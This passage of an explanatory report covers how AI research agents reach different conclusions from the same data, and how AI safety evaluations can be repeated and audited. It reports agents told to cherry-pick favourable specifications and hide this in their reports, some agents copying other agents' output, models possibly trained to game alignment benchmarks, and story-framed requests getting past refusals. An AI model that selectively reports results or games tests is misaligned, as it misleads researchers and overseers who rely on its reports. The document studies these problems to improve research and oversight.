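Even with perfect labels, Okafor has to decide which speeches to include, what to compare them with and how to calculate the standard error before she can run a regression, and another competent researcher might decide differently. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by giving 29 research teams the same soccer data and asking them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran and colleagues recount. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 would mean no difference (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*).

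Later studies of this kind were larger. In one, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In finance, 164 teams tested six hypotheses on shared trading data, which took 343 researchers a total of about 27 person-years. AI agents can now do similar work in about a day, which makes this kind of disagreement practical to study but also easier to exploit.

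### One question, eight analyses

Gao and Xiao define a fork as a choice with two or more defensible options and a specification as one complete path through the forks. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible specifications and reports every result.

Suppose Okafor asks whether politicians' speeches are more hostile in election years, and there are three forks with two options each. She can count all speeches or only long ones. She can compare all election-year speeches with all others, or compare each politician only with their own record in other years. And she can treat every speech as an independent observation, or allow for the fact that one politician's speeches resemble each other, which usually makes the standard error larger. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications, and the results might look like this:

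| Speeches | Comparison | Increase in hostile speeches (points) | p, speeches independent | p, speeches grouped by politician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All politicians together | 4.0 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| All | Each with their own record | 3.0 | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| Long only | All politicians together | 3.5 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Long only | Each with their own record | 3.1 | 0.039 | 0.121 |

All eight specifications show an increase, but it is significant at the 5% level in only five. A paper that reported only one specification could accurately call the effect significant or not significant, depending on which one it reported. Ten analysis choices with two options each would give 1,024 specifications.

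### Bertran and colleagues' 4,946 runs

Bertran and colleagues gave their AI agents three questions. One was the question about television news at the start of this report. Another used the soccer data, and the third used a randomised trial of whether AI help changes how long programmers take to finish a task. The researchers told the agents exactly what quantity to estimate, so disagreement could not come from agents measuring different things.

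The study used four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and five versions of the instructions, called personas. The standard version was neutral. A sceptical version told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false, and an enthusiastic version told it that the hypothesis was true. A confirmation-seeking version told it to search exhaustively for defensible specifications that favoured the hypothesis. The strongest version told it to maximise the evidence by any means and not to mention this in the report.

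Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the AI auditor's check for sound method. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs given sceptical, neutral or enthusiastic instructions, but 53% and 57% of runs given the two confirmation-seeking versions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

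Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. Its own runs had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. They may have been better, but a model may also tend to approve choices that it would make itself.

These results show how cheap selective reporting has become. Suppose 20% of sound analyses would support a hypothesis. A researcher who runs an agent ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of getting at least one report that supports it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so ten runs would cost about $17. The researcher could then publish a favourable report, with working code and a respectable method, without telling readers about the other nine runs.

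Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their exact prompts with their code and data, and to report results from a range of specifications. Publishing the prompt would expose the strongest persona, whose reports were supposed to hide their purpose. But readers still couldn't tell if someone had run a neutral prompt ten times and chosen the best result, so researchers should also disclose the number of runs, preferably with an automatic software log.

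Readers need the code as well. Balaji and colleagues compared the scripts and reports from 204 of the soccer runs and 19 of the original human teams. They could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code from the reports alone, and about 53% for the human teams. The choice that most influenced the agents' verdicts was how to estimate the standard errors, a detail many readers would skip over.

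Repeated agent runs can also help test a published result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one team from the soccer study and let them decide whatever the team had not specified. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference in that case.

### Does it matter what the agent believes?

Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic personas, but *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found a much larger effect of belief. Its agents received one paragraph stating an opinion and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. On the immigration question, the gap between agents with opposing opinions was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing opinions. The agents still disagreed when they analysed shuffled immigration figures, which had no real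 connection with people's attitudes.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the same immigration question. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy changed some of their methods but left their average estimates almost unchanged.

The results probably differ because the agents had different tasks. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds, saw the results of each round, and picked one model to report. The gap between opposing agents was close to zero in the first round, grew in later rounds, and widened again when they chose which model to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run, which leaves much less room for selection. The two studies also used different AI models, so this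 explanation isn't certain.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to choose the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 out of 20 to 18 out of 20, although the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%. Codex's verdicts in favour increased only slightly, from 3 to 5.

They attribute the change in Claude Code mainly to plans that no longer contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict. By their own counts, the number of plans with a rule fell only from 11 to 8, while verdicts in favour rose by 16, so the missing rules seem to explain only part of the change. At least six of the eight runs that still had a rule supported the hypothesis, compared with none of the 11 before. A written rule therefore gave little protection when the agent decided how to apply it. It would be safer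 to have a short script compute the verdict from the estimates, using a rule the researcher fixed in advance.

### 150 agents and six questions about a market

In November 2026, Gao and Xiao reported a pilot modelled on the study with 164 finance teams. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a large US stock fund and asked each to test six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

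A single choice often explained most of the disagreement. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6%. Both can be true because the fund's price rose over the period. This choice accounted for 95% of the variance between agents on volume. For three of the six hypotheses, however, the most important choice accounted for only 14% to 21% of the variance, so several choices must have mattered.

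Two other agents then wrote reviews of each report, and the agent that produced the report revised it. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the spread of estimates hardly changed for any hypothesis. Some estimates moved closer to the median and others moved further away.

The agents then saw the five reports with the highest ratings and revised their work again. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but Gao and Xiao think the agents were mostly imitating the reports. On volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been toward it.

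### Listing the choices and running all of them

Gao and Xiao concluded that running many agents mainly produces the same few choices over and over. They designed a procedure, agentic multiverse analysis, that instead lists the choices once for a published paper and tests them systematically:

1. An agent recomputes the paper's main estimates from the original data. The procedure stops if it can't.
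2. Another agent lists every plausible option at every fork. For the ten papers tested, this gave between 138 and 266 options each.
3. An independent agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid under a written rubric. It asks whether the option measures what the paper claims to measure, whether it is statistically sound for the study's design, and whether it merely repeats another option. The agent also chooses the significance test before anyone has run the alternatives.
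4. A program runs the selected combinations.
5. A separate agent checks the code and sends serious errors back for correction.
6. The last agents compare the most important choices with what the published paper says about them, then build the report with a script so that nobody copies numbers by hand.

The code check found five errors across ten papers that were serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and about 40 smaller ones. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomization test, which would have produced plausible but meaningless p-values.

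For each paper, Gao and Xiao report the share of valid specifications with the published sign, and the share that is also significant, which they call the survival rate. In Okafor's example, these are 100% and 63% (five of eight). Gao and Xiao also measure how much each fork changes the survival rate. All four specifications that treat speeches as independent are significant, but only one of the four that group them by politician is, so this fork changes the survival rate by 75 percentage points.

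Gao and Xiao ran the procedure on ten papers from a leading management journal, which they do not name, for a total of 1,755 specifications. These are six of the ten:

| Paper | Published sign | Survival | What the procedure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% | The result holds in every specification with the authors' preferred functional form |
| A | 100% | 30% | The direction is secure, but the effect is about half as large as published |
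| J | 93% | 47% | 90 of the 91 surviving specifications show an "effect" before the treatment happened |
| C | 95% | 3% | The authors calculated standard errors at too fine a level |
| H | 77% | 0% | No specification is significant under a test based on the random assignment |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published estimate relies on comparisons with units that had already received the treatment |

Paper C has the same problem as Okafor's third fork. The treatment applied to whole areas, so the units within an area were not independent. Allowing for this raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15. Paper J shows that a survival rate can also make a finding look stronger than it is, since an effect that appears before its supposed cause must come from something else.

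All ten papers passed the first step, so they were replicable, but their robustness ranged from good to very poor. In five papers, the data did not support an explicit claim the authors had made about a particular choice, such as that it did not affect the results. These counts don't show how common such problems are, because Gao and Xiao did not draw the ten papers as one random sample. A study can also have a low survival rate only because it was too small to detect a real effect reliably.

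An assessment cost between $28 and $96, so authors could easily afford to run one before submitting a paper. It is more informative than the automated reruns of published studies described earlier because it shows which choice changed the result.

### Do agents narrow the range of methods?

If most researchers use the same few models, their analyses may become more alike. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) found some evidence of this when they gave GPT-5.2 the task that the 164 finance teams had done. Its estimates varied less than the human teams', and on the more complex hypotheses they centred on different values from the humans'. A fair number of human teams removed outliers or excluded the opening and closing minutes of trading, but the model rarely did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices to GPT-5.2.

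Gao and Xiao's pilot supports the same conclusion. All 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a straight-line trend. None used relative changes, which 58% of the human teams used, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged fitting a trend.

Alizadeh and colleagues (June 2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that Codex's analyses were as diverse as those of human teams and Claude Code's were more diverse. They compared 20 runs of each agent with 20 human teams from the immigration study. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per human team. Neither agent used exactly the same statistical model as a human team.

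For Codex, this is true of the number of estimates but not of their variety. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the similarity of two statistical models by dividing the number of methodological decisions they shared by the number that appeared in either. The median similarity was 0.70 for pairs of Codex models, and about 0.45 both for pairs of Claude Code models and for pairs of models from the human teams. Claude Code's models were therefore about as varied as the human teams' models, and Codex's were clearly less varied. Both agents also used a narrower range of country samples than the human teams did.

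The studies' set-ups may explain much of the remaining difference. Huang and colleagues couldn't show the confidential trading data to the model, so the model wrote its code from a description of the data, and a program ran the code locally. The agents in the immigration study could explore the data, search the web and work at a high effort setting. Agents probably narrow some choices, but how much depends on the model and what it can access.

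This matters for a new statistic proposed in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, the m-value. Agents produce a large set of specifications that pass an AI review, and the m-value estimates how unusual a published result is among them:

m = 2 × (the share of specifications at least as extreme as the published result, in the same direction)

If 2% of the specifications give a result at least as positive as the published one, m is 0.04. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had picked their analyses at random from the agents' set. The study presents this as evidence of selective reporting. But about 20% of the human specifications used methods that the agents never tried. If agents explore a narrower range than people, some human results will look extreme even without selective reporting.

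### How much agreement is worth

Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents on the market data, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. An equally defensible measure gives the opposite sign, but someone who read only these agents' reports would think the question was settled. Among the Claude agents, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures for market efficiency, while all the Opus agents used another. If 50 Opus agents reach the same result, it may therefore be because they all made the same choice of measure.

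A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra agents. If n agents have errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of their estimates is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 agents are worth about two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about nine. Nobody knows the right correlation for a given question, but the strong preferences of each model family suggest that it is often far from zero.

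Agents may not work separately. In trial runs, some of Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied other agents' output, so the researchers put each one in an isolated container. Anyone who cites agreement between agents should report whether the agents could see each other's work and which models they used.

Agreement between different methods is better evidence. The 216 specifications for Paper A used different samples, outcome definitions and statistical settings, and all of them gave a positive estimate. The sign is therefore unlikely to depend on any one of those choices, though all 216 would share any error in the data.

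### Who decides which specifications are valid?

The choice of which specifications to include can determine the result. If Okafor includes all eight, the survival rate is 63%. If she rejects the four that treat speeches as independent, which is the better statistical judgement here, the rate falls to 25%. A researcher could protect a result by leaving out specifications that threaten it, and a hostile critic could make any finding look fragile by adding poor ones. Balaji and colleagues cite Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument that most multiverse analyses never justify the alternatives they include, and can become analytic "black holes" as a result.

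Gao and Xiao propose setting the rubric in advance and having an independent agent apply it before anyone runs the alternatives, so the agent can't reject an option because of its result. This guards against deliberate abuse, but it doesn't produce a single correct list of alternatives.

As a test of this, an OpenAI model repeated the whole procedure and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On Paper H it chose a different significance test, and survival rose from 0% to 38%. On one result in Paper D, survival fell from 78% to 0% because the model classed every test as uninformative with so few treated units. On Paper I, it never proposed a control for trends that the original procedure had included everywhere, and survival rose from 10% to 46%. A third model applied the rubric to four papers and authorised no headline p-value for two of them.

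Even a test chosen in advance can be changed later. For Paper A, the code reviewer found that the comparison periods overlapped the real policy change, so the researchers moved them further from it. The p-value for the specifications as a whole fell from 0.09 to 0.035. The change had a good reason, and Gao and Xiao disclose it, but it came after the original version had given a non-significant result.

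Human experts also often disagree about whether an analysis is sound. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, three reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training judged each of 40 agent analyses. At least two of the three found no major error in 31 of them, but agreement between individual reviewers was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best protection is probably to publish each option with its rating, the reason for that rating, and its estimate, even if the option was rejected, so that readers who disagree can recalculate the result.

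### Papers that AI systems write from start to finish

Some systems also choose the research question and write the paper. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* describes several, including AI Scientist-v2, whose developers claimed it produced the first entirely AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop. Another system, Kosmos, repeatedly searches the literature and analyses data before writing a report. Independent scientists rated 79.4% of the statements in its reports as accurate.

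Such ratings do not test reproducibility, and nobody appears to have published a systematic rerun of papers written entirely by AI. It would be useful both to rerun each paper's code and to give the system the same question and data 20 times to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. The experiments with AI analysts suggest that many papers would pass the first test but fail the second.

Some developers are building checks into their systems. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes agents that run whole studies with human participants. One agent compares the analysis plan with what the researchers registered before collecting data, and the system documents its analytical decisions as it works. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, Baker, Cain and colleagues (2026) warn that agents working on a researcher's own computer leave no verifiable record. They want agents to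 work on public computing platforms that record every action, which would also make it harder to hide unwanted runs.

For now, people should stay closely involved in checking such papers. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of assessing the reproducibility of quantitative social science. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without AI.

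## Repeating safety evaluations of AI models

A developer who calls a model safe enough to release bases that conclusion on the model's own outputs. Testers might ask the model for help with an attack, or give an agent a chance to cheat, and count how often it helps or cheats. Another laboratory that repeats the test can get a different count for several reasons.

| What differs | How it can change the result |
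|---|---|
| Model version | The provider may have updated the model under the same name, and proofs of which closed model ran are still slow |
| Software and tools | An agent with a code interpreter and web search may finish a task that the model alone cannot |
| Number of attempts | A model that succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 |
| Grader | Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 78% to 95% after people corrected the automatic grading |
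| Prompt wording | A model may refuse a blunt request but grant the same request inside a story |
| Chance | Random sampling changes the answers, and a change of hardware can do so even at temperature 0 |

The number of attempts matters especially for safety, because an attacker can keep trying. Two testers could correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same model and task if they allowed different numbers of attempts.

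### How precise a score is

Suppose a model refuses 160 of 200 harmful requests, or 80%. If the 200 are a random sample of the requests it might receive, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 86%. A second model that refuses 83% may be no safer. If the testers used a separate sample of 200 requests for each model, two equally safe models would differ by at least three points more than 40% of the time.

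Giving both models the same requests makes the comparison somewhat more precise. If the second model alone refuses 16 requests and the first alone refuses 10, the difference remains three points, but its standard error falls from 3.9 points to 2.5. That is still too large to show which model is safer.

Testers can also send each request several times. This reduces the uncertainty that comes from the model's random sampling, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. If the model refuses request i with probability pᵢ, and the testers send each of n requests K times, then

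variance of the score = (variance of pᵢ between requests + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K) / n

Suppose the model always refuses 120 of the 200 requests and refuses the other 80 half the time. The variance between requests is 0.06, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.10. With one run per request, the standard error is 2.8 points, as before. Ten runs reduce it to 1.9, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 1.7. Sending 2,000 different requests once each takes as many replies as ten runs of 200, but reduces the standard error to 0.9.

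Repeated runs still help show whether a published score can be replicated. In this example, two single runs of the same 200 requests on the same model would differ by more than six points about once in 20 comparisons. A laboratory that reran the test and got 74% instead of 80% should not conclude that the provider had changed the model.

A perfect score also leaves uncertainty. If a model refuses all 200 requests in a test, the testers can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than 1.5% of such requests. At a million such requests a day, that could mean nearly 15,000 daily failures. The real uncertainty is larger, because test writers rarely draw their questions at random, and ten variants of one request provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

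Capability results can change by more than such margins when repeated, as the nine-point standard deviation in Yuan and colleagues' hardware tests showed. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites a 2026 study that retested proposed improvements to the transformer, the standard design for language models, in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Most of the changes did not improve performance at that size, as an earlier study had also found.

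### An audit of 40 technical reports

Türkoğlu's own study, from November 2026, examined what developers of open-weight models report when they release a model. The sample was 40 technical reports, drawn at random from 64 eligible reports. In 28 of the 40, the developers presented parts of the model's design or training as new, making 73 such claims in all.

Developers had tested 19 of the 73 claims (26%) with a controlled comparison, in which they trained the model with and without the new part and kept its size, data and number of training tokens the same. For another 20 claims, they gave a comparison in which other things changed too. For the remaining 34, they gave no comparison. Only four of the 28 reports had a controlled comparison for every claim.

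| What developers disclosed | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Number of training tokens | 29 |
| Computing power used | 12 |
| Scores from rerunning the rival models under one set-up | 8 |
| An evaluation by a third party | 8 |
| More than one training run, or the spread across runs | 4 |
| The mixture of training data, in enough detail to rebuild it | 2 |

None of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards mentioned a second training run or a spread in results. A second full run can double the cost of training, so Türkoğlu doesn't expect every team to do one, but a developer can at least state that a result comes from a single run.

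The audit didn't count how many of the 73 claims had released code behind them. Türkoğlu examined code, but to see how much new models borrow from other models. Of 48 model designs added in 2025 to a widely used open-source library, 39 took at least two of their three main components from another model's code. This borrowing partly reflects the library's practice of writing new models as edits of old ones.

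Two language models read and coded every report for the audit, and a third settled their disagreements, which affected 33 of the 73 claims. A script confirmed that each supporting quotation existed, but no person has yet checked the models' interpretations of the quotations. The claims concern novelty, not safety, but a developer who credits a new training method with making a model safer needs the same comparison. The audit suggests that developers often don't run it or don't report it.

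### Why developers and testers keep evidence private

Publishing a safety test's questions helps others repeat the test, but it can also make the test worse, because the questions can end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a model would answer 70% of the questions correctly without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It will score about 76% every time the test is run, so repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem.

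A model can also learn to do well on a kind of test without seeing the exact questions. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

Other evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon would be the best proof that it can do so, but nobody should publish it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their evidence and conclusions.

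### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important test of this approach so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. If each model helps build the next, capabilities could grow faster than people can check them.

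Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

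Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted information, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

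A reader can still examine part of the case. METR analysed scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

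Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump in otherwise steady progress, but that this reading is untenable once the unreleased models are included. Outsiders can retest only the public models. METR could not retest the unreleased ones either, because it had neither requested nor received access to them. It used records and interviews to check Anthropic's reasoning and data, but did not repeat the measurements. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

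A related dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows why private evidence matters. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The measurements were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result sound more precise than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

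Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than it would like. METR's conclusion is better evidence than a statement from Anthropic alone, because METR controlled its own methods and published findings that were awkward for the company. But another team can't repeat the assessment from the published report, and a reader who doubts METR's judgement has little other evidence to consider.

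### Outside evaluators, private tests and methods without content

METR's earlier reviews suggest that redactions become more common as access gets deeper. Sato, writing for METR about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, listed only minor redactions, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. The absence of redactions may therefore mean only that the evaluators saw little that the company would want to withhold.

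The terms have since improved. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing their risk analysis, but it can still redact sensitive details.

Access lets evaluators find weak arguments that the public might miss. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and coarse questions. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal tests.

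Evaluators also need to be independent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about both their independence and the state of their science. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment but used free tokens from the company. METR states on its website that several AI companies have given it access and tokens. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if it takes no money.

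Cotra, who works at METR but writes for herself, has a more basic objection. She thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" safety claims because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers can't develop such standards if the evidence is hidden and everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She seems right about the long run. Financial auditors can work in confidence because accounting rules are public and widely debated. Evaluators of AI risk are still writing their rules, so other researchers need to see how they applied them.

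One compromise is to show the evidence to more people without publishing it. Byrne (2026), chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic to share METR's unredacted report confidentially by 11 December. He made the request in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, after Anthropic had declined his first request because disclosure could help other developers. Byrne accepts that as a reason not to publish the material, but not as a reason to withhold it from a committee that must judge the risk to the public.

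If testers keep the questions private, developers can't easily train models on them, and everyone can still compare the scores. Testers can publish a hash of the question file to prove later that they didn't change the questions between models. They can also publish half of a test, keep the other half private and compare the results. If a model does much better on the public half, it may have been trained on those questions. With 200 questions in each half and scores near 80%, though, the gap would have to be about eight percentage points to distinguish it from chance.

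Keeping questions secret protects a test only as long as they stay secret. Testing a closed model reveals the questions to its provider, so the testers need an agreement that nobody will train on them. Readers also can't judge whether hidden questions are ambiguous, have wrong answers or measure the intended danger.

Testers can reduce that problem by releasing the method without the content. For a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could publish the agent's software, the number of attempts, the grading rules and a table showing pass or fail for every question and run, without any text. Readers could then recompute the standard error and check whether the result depended on a few questions. Another qualified team could write new questions using the same method, which would be a stronger test than repeating the old ones.

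These remedies work best together. Insiders can examine the hidden questions and confirm that the testers followed the published method, while outsiders check the statistics. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

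### Registering a test before running it

Even a tester with full access can choose the number of attempts, the grader or the pass mark after seeing the results. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publish their predictions and methods before testing. For example, researchers might specify 400 dangerous tasks, ten attempts at each, a fixed set of tools and a named grader, and count the risk as low only if the model completes fewer than 20 tasks. If the model completes 24, they can't report the result for five attempts instead without readers being able to see the change.

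In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue that governments should demand preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results in AI research. Policymakers currently face a mix of reliable and unreliable findings, which makes it easier for companies to steer regulation in their favour. As a warning, the paper cites a 2010 economics study that linked high public debt to slow growth. Governments used it to support austerity, but researchers who tried to replicate it found calculation errors and no consistent trend.

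Larger samples should be easier to obtain in AI than in psychology or medicine, because most AI experiments don't need human volunteers. Negative results matter because a published success can be the lucky one among many failures, like a favourable report picked from ten agent runs. A policymaker who sees only the success may think that a useless safeguard works. Some developers report what failed. For example, OLMoE's developers, whose model was in Türkoğlu's audit, ran a controlled comparison and reported that a design feature called shared experts didn't help.

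The case for these reforms rests mainly on experience in other sciences, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams don't test whether the reforms would improve AI policy. They also concede that preregistration can lengthen projects and put more stress on researchers.

Delay is a serious objection to requiring a reviewed plan before every AI safety evaluation. METR published its review of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, almost four months later, and Google has replaced a model after eight weeks. Under such a requirement, many results would describe models that hardly anyone still used. A developer could also keep deploying a dangerous model while the testers waited for approval.

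The objection is strong if every model needs a new plan, but much weaker if each test has a standing one. Experts could review the questions, grading and pass mark once, and testers could then test each new model version within hours and publish every result, including failures. They would have to replace the questions regularly as models improved or the questions leaked. They would also need to be free to investigate surprising results, as long as they labelled that work exploratory. A company that considered its plan sensitive could publish only a hash of it and give the text to outside evaluators, who could later confirm that nobody had changed the pass mark.
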